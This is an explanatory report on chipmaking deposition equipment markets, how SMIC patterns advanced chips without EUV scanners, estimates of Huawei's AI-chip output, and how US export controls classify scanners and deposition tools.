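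Current flows through a transistor's channel between its two ends, the source and the drain. Atoms sit about 4% further apart in a germanium crystal than in a silicon one, so when a fab grows silicon-germanium at both ends, the material squeezes the silicon channel between them. In one of the two types of transistor that logic chips use, this makes charge move faster, so the fab gets a faster transistor without printing a smaller one.

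A 28 nm fab, whether in Shanghai or upstate New York, therefore already needs almost every film in the table except those specific to memory. YMTC in Wuhan and Micron need the same stacks of film for NAND. Fabs that build dense layers without EUV need even more deposition, because they use thin films on the sides of printed lines to multiply the pattern.

American fabs are ahead at the newest logic nodes, which use gate-all-around transistors. Intel makes these chips in Arizona, while SMIC's most advanced chips still use the previous design. In a gate-all-around transistor, the gate, which switches the current, surrounds thin sheets of silicon. The fab grows alternating sheets of silicon and silicon-germanium by epitaxy, etches the silicon-germanium away, and wraps each remaining sheet in gate films by ALD. ASM International estimates that moving from the last 3 nm design to 2 nm adds about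 $400 million of ALD and epitaxy equipment for every 100,000 wafers of monthly capacity, and that 1.4 nm will add another $450–500 million.

### Producer, Centura and Endura

Applied builds its deposition tools on platforms, which are standard frames that carry several process chambers and the robots that move wafers between them. A chipmaker orders a platform with chambers for the films it needs to deposit.

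Producer is the main platform for CVD. Applied Materials introduced it in 1998 and says chipmakers have used it at ten nodes. Its chambers come in pairs and it holds up to six wafers at once, which helps with the thick, routine films that every chip needs. Producer makes PECVD oxides and nitrides, low-k insulators, films that help lithography, and films that put strain on transistors. It also takes 150 mm and 200 mm wafers, so older fabs that make power chips and sensors can use it.

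Centura carries the epitaxy chambers. Applied Materials says the Centura Prime Epi grows source, drain and channel layers for chips in the 30-nanometre range and below. According to the company's *Centura Xtera Epi*, the newer Xtera is for gate-all-around logic and a future type of memory transistor, and leading contract chipmakers have already adopted it.

Endura is mainly used to deposit metals. It began with PVD and now combines PVD, CVD and ALD chambers. Converge Digest's *Applied Materials targets 2nm GAA nodes with new deposition systems* covered the latest addition, Trillium, an ALD system for the metal gates of gate-all-around transistors.

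Applied Materials' *2025 annual report* describes the company's range as the most comprehensive in the industry. Few would dispute its breadth, but Applied's claims to lead particular markets need more care. Castellano, a market analyst who sells competing data, criticizes such claims in *Applied Materials Lost Share Across Key Semiconductor Equipment Markets in 2025* (Castellano, 2026). He cites a 2022 claim that Applied was the top supplier of electron-beam inspection systems, which was true, but those systems were a niche and KLA dominated inspection as a whole.

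### Market shares by type of deposition

Deposition covers separate markets that work differently, which a single figure would hide. The table's ALD and epitaxy figures for ASM International are the company's own. Kokusai Electric, a Japanese specialist in batch machines, has the largest share of batch ALD. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that share at about 70%, and Quartr's *Kokusai Electric (6525) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2025) reports a record of more than 70% for 2024. The batch CVD figure comes from a news article reposted on SemiWiki as *Kokusai Electric is fresh out of restructuring*.

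| Type of deposition | Leading or known share | Other main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Single-wafer ALD | ASM International, over 55% | Applied, Lam, Tokyo Electron |
| Batch ALD | Kokusai, about 70% | Tokyo Electron |
| Batch CVD | Kokusai, 34% (2023) | Tokyo Electron |
| Epitaxy for leading-edge chips | ASM International, 25% (2024), in second place | Applied, almost certainly the leader |
| PVD | Applied, around 80% on older industry estimates | Ulvac and Canon Anelva of Japan |
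| PECVD | Applied and Lam lead; good public figures are scarce | ASM International in low-k films |

ASM International valued the single-wafer ALD market at about $3.0 billion in 2024 and silicon epitaxy at about $1.5 billion. Together they make up about a sixth of all deposition spending. Most of the spending goes to PECVD, PVD, tungsten and furnaces, and Applied is strongest in PECVD and PVD. A list of ALD leaders is therefore a misleading guide to who supplies most of a fab's deposition machines.

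A chipmaker that lost access to Applied Materials' tools could still turn to Lam for PECVD and tungsten, to ASM International for epitaxy, and to ASM International, Lam or Tokyo Electron for ALD. Applied's PVD tools would be the hardest to replace. Ulvac and Canon Anelva make capable machines, but they would have to expand greatly, and they have less experience with the metal films in advanced logic. For the other films, Applied is an important supplier among several, whereas a fab that lost ASML could turn only to Nikon for immersion scanners.

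Applied Materials' chief executive, Gary Dickerson, said in November 2025 that foreign competitors could still reach Chinese customers that Applied was no longer able to serve, according to TrendForce's *Applied Materials Flags a 2026 China Fab Spending Drop* (2025). The company also warns in its annual report that American export controls may give international competitors an advantage. Applied would gain if Washington believed this, since it would prefer rules that also bind its rivals. But the complaint only makes sense if the rivals' machines are good enough for Chinese fabs to buy.

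A buyer cut off from every American supplier would lose Lam as well as Applied. ASM International and the Japanese companies could still cover ALD, epitaxy and furnaces well. PECVD would be a much bigger problem, because the strongest sellers are Applied and Lam, and ASM International calls its own position there a niche. Chinese toolmakers now sell PECVD and PVD machines too. In November 2025 an analyst asked Applied whether they threatened its PVD business, according to Statementdog's *應用材料 (AMAT) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. Applied replied that its PVD sales had grown that year in the markets where it could compete.

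### Combined tools and the vacuum

Some of Applied's machines are harder to replace than one would expect from the market shares, because they perform several steps without exposing the wafer to air. Air and moisture react with a fresh metal surface within seconds. A little oxide hardly matters on a thick film, but when a film is only a few nanometres thick, its boundary with the next material can determine how well the whole structure conducts.

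Copper atoms in a chip's wiring drift into the surrounding insulator, so fabs line each trench and each via, the vertical connection between two levels of wiring, with a barrier film. The film conducts poorly and takes up room. In a trench 12 nm wide, a 3 nm lining on each wall leaves 6 nm for copper. At the bottom of a via, the film also lies across the current's path. Applied Materials warned in 2021 that via resistance would rise tenfold between the 7 nm and 3 nm nodes without a new method.

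One of Applied Materials' Endura systems combines seven technologies under high vacuum, including ALD, PVD, CVD and measurement. Applied Materials says the machine uses selective ALD, which deposits the barrier on the insulating walls but leaves the metal at the bottom of the via bare. The machine also heats the copper so that the metal flows into narrow features without leaving hollows. Selective growth depends on the state of each surface, so the machine has to treat the metal and deposit the barrier without exposing the wafer to air in between.

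A later version adds a film of ruthenium and cobalt. According to Applied Materials, this thins the liner by a third, to 2 nm, and lowers the wires' electrical resistance by up to 25%. In the 12 nm trench, 2 nm linings would leave 8 nm for copper instead of 6 nm. The company also says all leading logic chipmakers are adopting the system. The performance figures come from a product announcement and are hard for outsiders to check, but chipmakers would be unlikely to pay for so complicated a machine if separate ones worked as well.

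Older nodes use a simpler form of the same idea. A typical 28 nm process cleans the via, deposits a tantalum-based barrier and adds a thin copper seed layer in one Endura-type machine, then fills the rest by electroplating. Applied Materials' Producer platform removes copper oxide from the wires just before depositing the barrier film that covers them, so that the film sticks. The company designed that film to work with Black Diamond, its low-k insulator.

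This makes it hard to replace one step at a time. A fab that wanted another company's barrier film would have to either break the vacuum to move the wafer or replace the cleaning, barrier and seed steps together, which would require a rival that is good at all three. Applied has an advantage because it makes more of the necessary chambers than anyone else.

Rivals can integrate steps too, however. ASM International attaches a surface-cleaning chamber to its epitaxy machine to keep the silicon pristine before growth. Castellano doubts that a broad product range protects Applied, because he finds that it lost share of the markets it serves in 2025 while Lam, KLA and ASML gained. He concludes that leadership depends increasingly on the most critical process steps and less on breadth. One year's figures can't confirm this, because shares can shift when chipmakers change what they buy, even if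 no fab switches supplier.

### Qualified recipes

A fab's recipe for a film lists the gases, flow rates, pressure, temperature, plasma power and time for each stage. The same recipe produces a different film in another company's machine, because the gas inlet, the chamber walls and the distance from the inlet to the wafer are different. Engineers have to search for new settings that reproduce the old film's thickness, stress, density and electrical properties, and they may never match all of them.

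A fab that changes a deposition machine also has to check later steps. Engineers tuned the etch to the old film's density and the polishing to its hardness, and a new film with more stress can bend the wafer enough to misalign the chip's layers. The fab may have to adjust several other machines and then requalify its products, as it would after changing scanners. However, it needs no new masks and can usually move one film at a time to the new machine.

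Toolmakers compete hardest before production starts. A chipmaker tests rival machines, names one the "tool of record" for a manufacturing step, and orders more of them as output grows. According to ASM International, customers base the choice largely on work in the toolmaker's laboratory or on a single machine in the fab, and they may run the chosen model for more than 20 years. Envalith's summary of risk statements by Kokusai, a rival of ASM International, says high switching costs make it difficult for Kokusai to sell to chipmakers that already use a competitor's equipment.

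Applied has designed its newer machines to keep old recipes useful. Several types of process can move between the Centura Prime Epi and the epitaxy system it replaced, so a customer that stays with Applied avoids some of the requalification. Service contracts also tie customers to Applied. At the end of October 2025, its backlog of service work was $7.14 billion, slightly more than its $7.11 billion backlog of chipmaking systems.

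Even so, chipmakers change suppliers when a new node forces them to develop new recipes anyway. ASM International reports that its share of epitaxy for leading-edge chips rose from 12% in 2020 to 25% in 2024, and its share of epitaxy layers rose from 22% to 33% with the move to gate-all-around. Buyers also have some power over suppliers. Two customers provided about a third of Applied's revenue in fiscal 2025, and companies of that size can afford to qualify a second machine.

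An American chipmaker can therefore wait until the next node to choose its deposition tools. A Chinese fab that lost Applied's parts and support would have to requalify films on lines already in production, at nodes where it otherwise had no reason to change them.

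## How does a chipmaker without extreme ultraviolet machines make advanced chips?

A chipmaker that can't buy extreme ultraviolet machines makes its densest layers by multi-patterning on immersion deep ultraviolet scanners, using either repeated exposures or extra deposition and etching. SMIC has used multi-patterning to match the density of TSMC's 6 nm process, but the extra steps make its wafers slower and more expensive to produce and probably leave fewer working chips on each wafer.

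### Repeated exposure and etching

An immersion scanner can't print lines at a pitch (the distance from one line to the next) below about 76 nm in one exposure. The most direct way to reach 40 nm, about the pitch of the tightest wires in TSMC's 7 nm process, is litho-etch-litho-etch, which splits the pattern between two masks. Each mask carries every other line at a pitch of 80 nm, which the scanner can print. The fab prints the lines from the first mask and etches them into a hard mask on top of the layer to be patterned. It then strips the resist, coats the wafer again, prints the second set of lines halfway between the first, and etches them into the same hard mask. A final etch transfers the whole pattern, now at a pitch of 40 nm, into the layer below.

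The fab has to etch between the exposures because the light from both would add up in a single coat of resist. The bright stripes of one image would fall on the dark stripes of the other, and the resist would receive nearly the same dose everywhere.

The main weakness of this method is that the exposures are hard to align. If the lines are 20 nm wide with 20 nm gaps, and the second exposure lands 2.5 nm to one side, the gaps alternate between 17.5 and 22.5 nm. ASML allows an error of that size between two of its NXT:1980Di scanners. With three or four exposures, the fab has more pairs of lines to keep apart and less room between them. According to ChinaTalk's *Litho World & Commerce*, early 7 nm chips needed three to four passes for a handful of critical layers, more than anyone had attempted with immersion scanners.

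### Self-aligned patterning

Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) uses a film to set the distance between lines. To get from a pitch of 80 nm to 40 nm, a fab would work roughly as follows:

1. It deposits a sacrificial layer, prints lines 80 nm apart and etches them into it, trimming each line to a width of 20 nm. These temporary lines are called mandrels.
2. It coats the mandrels with a film 20 nm thick, usually by atomic layer deposition (ALD), so that the film is as thick on their sides as on top.
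3. It etches straight down until the film has gone from all the flat surfaces. The film on the sides of the mandrels is much taller, so it survives as upright strips, called spacers.
4. It removes the mandrels with a chemical that leaves the spacers standing.

Each printed line has now become two spacers, 20 nm wide and 40 nm apart, which serve as the stencil for the layer below.

Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) repeats the process to reach a pitch of 20 nm. This time the fab makes the mandrels 30 nm wide and the film 10 nm thick, which leaves 10 nm strips at a pitch of 40 nm. It etches these strips into a second sacrificial layer, coats them with another 10 nm film, etches straight down again and removes the strips. Every 80 nm of wafer now holds four lines, each 10 nm wide.

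Misalignment can't shift the two spacers on a mandrel relative to each other, because the same film forms both. But errors in film thickness now matter more. If the first film in the SAQP example came out 1 nm too thick, two of the four gaps would grow from 10 to 11 nm and another would shrink to 8 nm.

Alignment is also a problem when the fab cuts the lines. Spacers form closed loops around the mandrels, and the method produces only parallel lines that run the full length of the pattern, so the fab must use extra masks to cut the lines wherever a wire should end. To avoid damaging a neighbouring line, the fab has to place the edge of each cut in the gap between the two lines. That gap is 20 nm wide at a pitch of 40 nm but only 10 nm at a pitch of 20 nm. Cuts for such fine lines are also too small and too close together for one immersion exposure, so the fab has to divide them among several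 masks.

### The extra deposition and etching

Chipmakers don't publish their process steps, and real sequences vary. The table gives a simplified count for one layer, from depositing the hard mask to etching the finished pattern. It counts mandrel removal as an etch and omits resist coating, cleaning and the steps for cuts.

| Method | Final pitch | Exposures before cuts | Depositions | Etches |
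|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single exposure | 80 nm | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Litho-etch-litho-etch | 40 nm | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| SADP | 40 nm | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| SAQP | 20 nm | 1 | 5 | 8 |

An EUV scanner can print a 40 nm pitch in one exposure, with about as much deposition and etching as other single-exposure processes. A fab without one that uses self-aligned double patterning (SADP) needs two more depositions and three more etches for the same layer, plus the steps that cut the lines. EUV's advantage is smaller at a 20 nm pitch, because standard EUV machines also need multi-patterning below a pitch of about 26 nm.

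A chipmaker without EUV needs more deposition and etching machines, especially ALD machines, because the spacers must be even to a fraction of a nanometre. Barring EUV machines from China therefore made Chinese advanced fabs more dependent on American and Japanese toolmakers, and on ASML's immersion scanners.

### Cycle time and yield

Extra masks lengthen production. WikiChip's figures for TSMC's 5 nm process were about 81 masks with EUV and 115 without. If a wafer with 87 masks takes two to three months, 34 more masks would add roughly three to five weeks at the same rate. The delay also slows improvement, because engineers who change a step to raise yield must wait longer to test finished chips.

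Yield also falls, because losses compound with each mask. If each mask ruined 0.5% of the remaining chips, 67% would work after 81 masks but only 56% after 115. The actual drop is probably larger, since the added steps are among the hardest. According to Fudzilla, each additional patterning step makes the lines rougher and exposes the wafer to more defects.

### What teardowns reveal about SMIC

SMIC says little about its advanced processes, so most public knowledge of them comes from laboratories that slice up Huawei phone processors and photograph the cross-sections. The spacing between features shows whether a layer needed double or quadruple patterning, but not which scanner printed it.

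SMIC has shipped three generations of 7 nm-class chips. N+1 appeared in 2022 and N+2 in Huawei's Kirin 9000s processor in 2023. N+3 is in the Kirin 9030, which powers Huawei's Mate 80 Pro phones. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) compares a Kirin 9030 with a cheap MediaTek phone chip made on TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process that uses some EUV. The table's patterning methods for the gates and the fourth wiring layer are inferences from the spacing of those features.

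| Feature | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 | Patterning at SMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fins, the silicon ridges that carry current | about 32 nm | 34 nm | SAQP |
| Gates | 57 nm | 57 nm | Double |
| Lowest wires (M0) | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm | SAQP |
| Second wiring layer (M1) | 38 nm | 57 nm | SADP |
| Third wiring layer (M2) | 40 nm | 40 nm | SADP |
| Fourth wiring layer (M3) | 44 nm | 40 nm | Double |
| Density, million transistors per mm² | 113.4 | 107.7 | |

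SMIC appears to make the fins by the textbook method, printing mandrels 128 nm apart and quadrupling the pattern to reach a 32 nm pitch. The fifth to seventh wiring layers have a pitch of 80–82 nm, just wide enough for a single immersion exposure. If SMIC used SADP for every layer that needs doubling, the six dense layers in the table would take 16 more depositions and 24 more etches than six single exposures, by the simplified count above.

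The lowest wires in N+3 are closer together than those in 18A, Intel's newest process, which has shipped with a spacing of 36 nm. Ahmad and Wagner warn against reading much into this, because those wires only connect transistors within a small group. SMIC also fit more transistors into the same area by changing the layout, for example by placing each gate's contact directly above the transistor instead of beside it.

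TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) called N+3 an important sign of how close SMIC is to a true 5 nm equivalent. But Rajesh Krishnamurthy, an analyst at the same firm, wrote that it was still substantially less scaled than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes and expected serious yield problems, according to 3DTested's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date*. Ahmad and Wagner's density data supports his comparison. They put a hypothetical SMIC successor with 137.8 million transistors per mm² on a par with TSMC's N5, which would make N+3 about 18% less dense than N5.

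The laboratories disagree about where the improvement came from. According to Fudzilla, TechInsights found little change in the spacing of fins and gates and attributed most of the gain to the wiring. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC shrank the gate pitch by 9.5% from N+2, and the height of its standard logic cells by the same proportion. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, competes with TechInsights and took its pictures of the older chip from another source, so its report alone wouldn't settle the question. But the areas on the chip support its account. Two reductions of 9.5% should shrink a circuit's area by about 18%, and the memory blocks in the processor's shared cache did shrink by 18%. A change in cell height alone would have saved about half as much.

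Chips made on SMIC's N+3 process perform worse than their density suggests. The fastest core in Huawei's Kirin 9030 draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work on 1 watt. Ahmad and Wagner attribute the gap to both the older class of process and Huawei's core designs, so it doesn't measure SMIC's manufacturing alone.

### Conflicting estimates of yield and cost

Nobody outside SMIC and its customers knows the yields, and the published estimates differ by a factor of two. The American Enterprise Institute, citing a March 2025 item from the hardware site TechPowerUp, says SMIC's 5 nm process has yields as low as 20% and costs 40–50% more than TSMC's. The Hindustan Times reported in December 2026 that industry insiders put the yield of advanced chips made with older lithography tools at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%.

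SMIC may have improved between the two dates, and the estimates may refer to different processes. Chip size could also explain the whole difference. A larger chip is more likely to contain a defect, and a common approximation is

yield = e^(−area × defect density)

The two published yield figures can't be compared directly because neither comes with a chip size, and larger chips are more likely to contain a defect. The Kirin 9030 measures about 140 mm², whereas a large AI processor may measure around 650 mm². If 20% of a fab's 650 mm² chips worked, about 71% of its 140 mm² chips would work at the same density of defects. If 40% of the large chips worked, about 82% of the small ones would. Makers of AI processors can also switch off the broken parts of some flawed chips and sell them, which raises the commercial yield.

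The 40–50% higher cost could also refer to either a wafer or a working chip, but a wafer makes more sense. If a working chip cost only 40–50% more at a quarter of TSMC's yield, SMIC's wafers would have to be much cheaper than TSMC's, even though they need more steps. If the figure refers to wafers and TSMC's yield is 80%, SMIC's cost per working chip would be 5.6 to 6 times TSMC's at a 20% yield and 2.8 to 3 times at a 40% yield. Few commercial customers would pay that if they could buy from TSMC. Huawei can't buy from TSMC, and state support helps Chinese firms absorb the losses.

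### Huawei's Ascend output

Estimates of how many Ascend AI processors Huawei produced in 2025 range from 200,000 to 800,000. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cites several of them. The American government estimated that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 within China. Press reports gave the equivalent of 250,000 units of the 910C, then Huawei's most powerful model. Another analysis suggested 800,000.

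Much of the difference comes from what each estimate counts. The American Enterprise Institute says that most of the 800,000 came from TSMC-made wafers that Huawei had stockpiled before sanctions cut it off. The committee describes the stockpile as wafers of high-bandwidth memory from a "foundry", or contract chipmaker. The institute's account is more plausible, because foundries such as TSMC make logic chips and the main memory makers sell their own chips. If the institute is right, the lower estimates are a better guide to what SMIC itself produced.

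The committee also cites an expectation that American companies would produce and deploy more than 14 million AI chips in the United States in 2025. China's 200,000 to 250,000 would be 1.4–1.8% of that. Many of the American chips were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which has two to four times the performance of a 910C, so the percentage would have been lower still if measured by computing power.

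The institute gives Huawei's 2026 target as 1.6 million logic dies, which are single pieces of silicon cut from a wafer. Each 910C contains two, so the target would be enough for 800,000 of those processors. In the analysis behind the 800,000 estimate for 2025, however, projected output falls to about 300,000 in 2026 if China remains short of high-bandwidth memory.

### How many wafers could the scanners expose?

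The American Enterprise Institute argues that lithography won't hold Huawei back. It assumes that Chinese buyers received 70% of the 129 immersion scanners ASML shipped in 2024, or about 90 machines, and that each can make up to 2.4 million wafer passes a year. It concludes that the 90 machines could sustain "several million" wafer starts of 7 nm-class chips.

The institute took the 70% figure from *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), a commentary by the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank. The figure isn't in ASML's published accounts, which don't break down unit sales by both country and machine type. The House Select Committee on the CCP gives the same share, along with 64% for dry scanners and 59% for all lithography systems, from data it obtained from the toolmakers.

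These percentages agree with ASML's totals. ASML's *Presentation Investor Relations Q4 FY 2024* (2025) lists 129 immersion scanners, 245 dry scanners of all wavelengths and 44 EUV machines, or 418 systems in all. Adding 70% of the immersion scanners to 64% of the dry ones gives about 247, which is 59% of the total. The same calculation for 2023 gives the committee's figure of 44%. Sales by value also fit. According to heise online's *Lithography systems*, China accounted for 41% of ASML's system sales in 2024, or about €8.9 billion. The 90 immersion scanners, which the institute prices at $5–7 billion in total, would make up between half and three-quarters of that.

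The 70% figure is therefore probably right for machines sent to China. But it is too high for Chinese-owned companies if it includes scanners for the Chinese plants of foreign firms such as Samsung and SK Hynix, so 90 is best treated as an upper limit.

The rest of the estimate needs larger corrections. To make 2.4 million passes a year, a scanner would have to process 275 wafers an hour without stopping. The institute also doesn't say how many of a 7 nm chip's 80 or more lithography steps need an immersion scanner. About a dozen critical layers need two to four immersion passes each, or 24 to 48 in all, and some less critical layers need one, so a total of 40 to 60 is a reasonable assumption.

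| Correction | Assumption | Wafers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical maximum | 216 million passes, 40–60 per wafer | 3.6–5.4 million |
| Downtime and slower running | 4,000 wafers a day per scanner | 2.2–3.3 million |
| Scanners used for memory and mature chips | 10–25% of capacity left for advanced logic | 0.2–0.8 million |

The last assumption is the least certain. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, Chinese chipmakers nearly tripled their orders for the NXT:1980i between 2023 and 2024, purportedly for mature fabs. American rules restricted advanced Chinese fabs' purchases of that model, but not those of other Chinese buyers. If most of the machines went to mature fabs, as the buyers said, advanced logic would get only a small share.

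Even the lowest result supports the institute's main conclusion. About 80 dies of 650 mm² fit on a wafer, so at yields of 20–40% each wafer provides 16 to 32 working dies. Huawei would need 50,000 to 100,000 wafers to make 1.6 million dies, which is a quarter to a half of the lowest capacity in the table. At 60 passes per wafer, 100,000 wafers would keep about four scanners busy for a year. Phone processors and other chips also need capacity, and a production line needs more scanners than this to keep wafers moving. But one year's scanner purchases should easily cover Huawei's target, which suggests that something other than scanner time limited its output in 2025.

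### Denser chips or more chips

David Dai of the broker Bernstein told the Hindustan Times that China's chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with their current tools. The teardown measurements show that SMIC has little room left with double patterning. Halving the 76 nm limit of a single immersion exposure gives 38 nm, exactly the pitch of N+3's second wiring layer. Quadruple patterning could in principle reach 19 nm, but SMIC's tightest features are still at about 32 nm.

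Some further shrinking is therefore physically possible. Ahmad and Wagner describe a possible N+4 process that would tighten the gate pitch to 54 nm and probably move the second and third wiring layers to quadruple patterning. It would match the density that TSMC reached with N5 in 2020. They judge each change plausible but expect the combination to be harder than the step from N+2 to N+3, with higher costs and less tolerance for error. Dai's remark is more accurate as a judgement about what makes commercial sense than as a statement of a physical limit.

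Huawei plans to stack layers of working transistors, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Its roadmap shows 215 million transistors per mm² by 2030 and 295 million in 2031. These figures count the transistors in every layer over the same area, so they aren't comparable with the density of a single-layer chip. Each layer also needs its own processed silicon, so the fabs must produce more wafers.

China can also get more computing power by producing more of the chips it can already make. CNAS argues that enough low-yield chips could speed up China's AI progress, and that China's rapid construction of power plants makes it easier to supply the extra electricity they use. AEI's *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* describes Huawei as close to making advanced AI chips by the millions. SMIC is also licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to the Hua Hong group at the government's direction, according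 to Ahmad and Wagner, so advanced production could spread beyond SMIC's own fabs.

The capacity calculation suggests that output could grow, but it had not grown that way by 2025. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that SMIC's advanced logic capacity had expanded only slightly since the United States put the company on its Entity List in 2020. Every Ascend processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce. Until CXMT increases its production of this memory, as it plans to, better yields at SMIC would give Huawei more logic dies than it could use.

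## Which export rules on this equipment are in force, and how do they work?

A chipmaking machine may need an export licence because of what it can do or because of who will use it. The United States applies both tests, while the Netherlands and Japan rely mainly on the first. All three governments require a licence to send China the newest immersion scanners and the deposition tools for the most advanced transistors. An ordinary deposition machine can still go without a licence to a Chinese fab that makes older generations of chips, as long as the seller knows that the fab does so and the buyer is not on an American blacklist.

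### Controls on machines and controls on users

A list-based control describes a machine by measurable properties, such as a scanner's overlay, and applies to every buyer in the countries it covers. Sellers find it easy to follow because they know their machines' specifications. But one machine can serve several nodes, so any limit officials set for scanners will either let through machines that an advanced fab can use or stop machines that a mature fab wants.

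An end-use control applies regardless of the goods' technical specifications, so it can cover something as simple as a valve. The seller needs a licence if it knows that the goods will go to a certain kind of fab or to a certain company. American law treats awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a seller can't escape the rule by declining to ask about its customers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs both kinds of control under the Export Administration Regulations. Its Commerce Control List gives each type of item a code. In 3B001, for example, the 3 stands for electronics and the B for production equipment. The regulations cover goods in the United States, American goods anywhere and, under BIS's foreign direct product rule, some goods that foreign companies make with American technology.

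### The American rules since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first broad controls on chipmaking equipment on 7 October 2022. It created a class, 3B090, for equipment essential to making advanced chips, restricted sales to fabs that make such chips, and limited the help Americans could give those fabs. A year later, its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) moved that equipment into the older classes 3B001 and 3B002 and added more types. The rule required licences for shipments to Macau and to countries under an American arms embargo, which include China.

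The third step was the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which took effect on 2 December 2024. BIS added two classes of equipment, 3B993 and 3B994, and new controls on high-bandwidth memory. In a companion rule, it added about 140 organisations to the Entity List. BIS wrote that it had designed its controls since 2022 to affect advanced chips without significantly disrupting commercial supply chains, and acknowledged that such targeted controls tend to be more complex than broad ones.

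The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and deals mainly with chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS now requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, and for shipping such chips to five more countries, including Singapore and Malaysia. The rule also covers the design and fabrication of advanced chips, so toolmakers have to check their older end-use guidance against it.

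### How BIS classifies scanners

BIS classifies DUV scanners by two numbers. The first is resolution, which it calculates with the engineers' formula, setting k1 to its physical limit of 0.25. The 45 nm threshold separates ASML's immersion scanners, at about 36 nm, from its best dry scanner, at about 52 nm. The international control list that BIS had followed before used a k1 of 0.35, which gives about 50 nm for the same immersion scanners and would have left them uncontrolled.

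The second number is overlay, measured on one machine that prints both layers. It separates newer immersion scanners from older ones. The table combines ASML's models with the thresholds, as of August 2026, in *The Commerce Control List* on eCFR, the online edition of the American regulations.

| Scanner | American class | When a shipment to China needs an American licence |
|---|---|---|
| EUV | 3B001 | Always |
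| Immersion, overlay of 1.50 nm or less (NXT:2000i and later) | 3B001 | Always |
| Immersion, overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nm (NXT:1970i, 1980i) | 3B993 | Under separate regional-stability conditions, and for restricted companies and fabs |
| Immersion, overlay above 2.40 nm | 3B991 | For restricted companies and fabs |
| Dry 193 nm, 248 nm and i-line | 3B991 | For restricted companies and fabs |

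The table assumes that the American regulations apply to the machine, which isn't always true of a scanner built in the Netherlands.

The NXT:1980Di has an overlay of 1.6 nm, a tenth of a nanometre above the 1.50 nm limit for the strictest class, which is a small difference for a fab. The limit set by BIS in effect separates two products in ASML's catalogue and doesn't correspond to any change in the physics of chipmaking.

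BIS also controls upgrades, since ASML can improve scanners that fabs already own. Class 3B001 covers add-ons that reduce an immersion scanner's overlay to 1.5 nm or less and improve its resolution. Class 3B993 covers hardware that raises the throughput of a listed scanner by more than 1%, or about three wafers an hour on a scanner that prints 275. In the December 2024 rule, BIS added that software keys that unlock controlled hardware must be treated the same way as the matching software.

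### How BIS classifies deposition tools

No single number ranks deposition tools the way overlay ranks scanners, so BIS defines the tools it controls by the film, the method and sometimes the shape of the gap that the film must fill. Class 3B001 has 18 entries for deposition equipment and another for silicon epitaxy. Class 3B993 repeats some of them with looser limits and so covers less advanced machines. Class 3B994 covers ion implanters and some measuring instruments but no scanners or deposition tools.

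| Film | Stricter class, 3B001 | Looser class, 3B993 |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon hard mask | Plasma-enhanced CVD, over 2 µm thick and denser than 1.7 g/cm³ | Any CVD carbon layer denser than 1.6 g/cm³ |
| Silicon-carbon insulator in narrow gaps, made with a remote plasma | Dielectric constant under 4.4, gaps under 35 nm wide, pitch under 45 nm | Dielectric constant under 5.3, gaps under 70 nm wide, pitch under 100 nm |
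| High-k film in very deep holes | Dielectric constant over 40, holes over 200 times as deep as wide | Dielectric constant over 35, holes over 50 times as deep as wide |
| Silicon or silicon-germanium epitaxy | Built-in cleaning chamber, growth at 685 °C or below | No entry |
| Barrier or liner grown only on chosen surfaces | Atomic layer deposition with an organometallic compound | No entry |

The k in "low-k" and "high-k" is the dielectric constant. DRAM capacitors need a high k, so the entry for high-k films in very deep holes is aimed at DRAM.

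Several entries closely match Applied Materials' newest products. The epitaxy entry covers low-temperature growth, which suits gate-all-around transistors because too much heat would blur the boundary between silicon and silicon-germanium. Another covers machines that line copper wiring with cobalt or ruthenium and then sputter copper in a separate chamber, as Applied's combined Endura systems do. The selective-barrier entry covers the method that leaves the metal at the bottom of a via bare.

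Most deposition at mature nodes uses tools that meet none of these descriptions. A plasma-enhanced CVD machine for ordinary silicon dioxide or silicon nitride falls into 3B991, a broad class that BIS controls only for anti-terrorism reasons. Those controls don't apply to China, so selling the machine to a Chinese buyer doesn't require a licence on the basis of its classification alone.

Most of the entries also depend on what the toolmaker designed the equipment to do. A scanner's overlay is in its data sheet, but the film a chamber can deposit depends partly on the recipe. Classifying a flexible deposition tool therefore takes more judgement, and the seller is the first to make it.

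### The advanced-node test

The machine's class hardly matters for fabs that make advanced chips, which BIS calls "advanced-node" integrated circuits. These include logic chips at 16 or 14 nm and below, or with any transistor that isn't flat, and NAND flash with 128 layers or more. BIS first used a half-pitch of 18 nm for DRAM, then switched in December 2024 to tests of memory-cell size and density.

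The end-use rule is section 744.23 of the regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, last updated in February 2025. It requires a licence for any item under American jurisdiction if the seller knows that a Chinese plant making advanced-node chips will use it to develop or produce chips. Both a basic deposition machine and a replacement seal need a licence for such a plant.

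A second provision applies when the seller knows that a Chinese plant makes chips but doesn't know whether they are advanced. The seller then needs a licence for any chipmaking equipment, material, software or technology in the electronics section of the control list, which includes class 3B991. To sell ordinary CVD machines without this licence, a seller must therefore find out enough about the fab to conclude that it is mature, which is harder if the customer doesn't provide the information.

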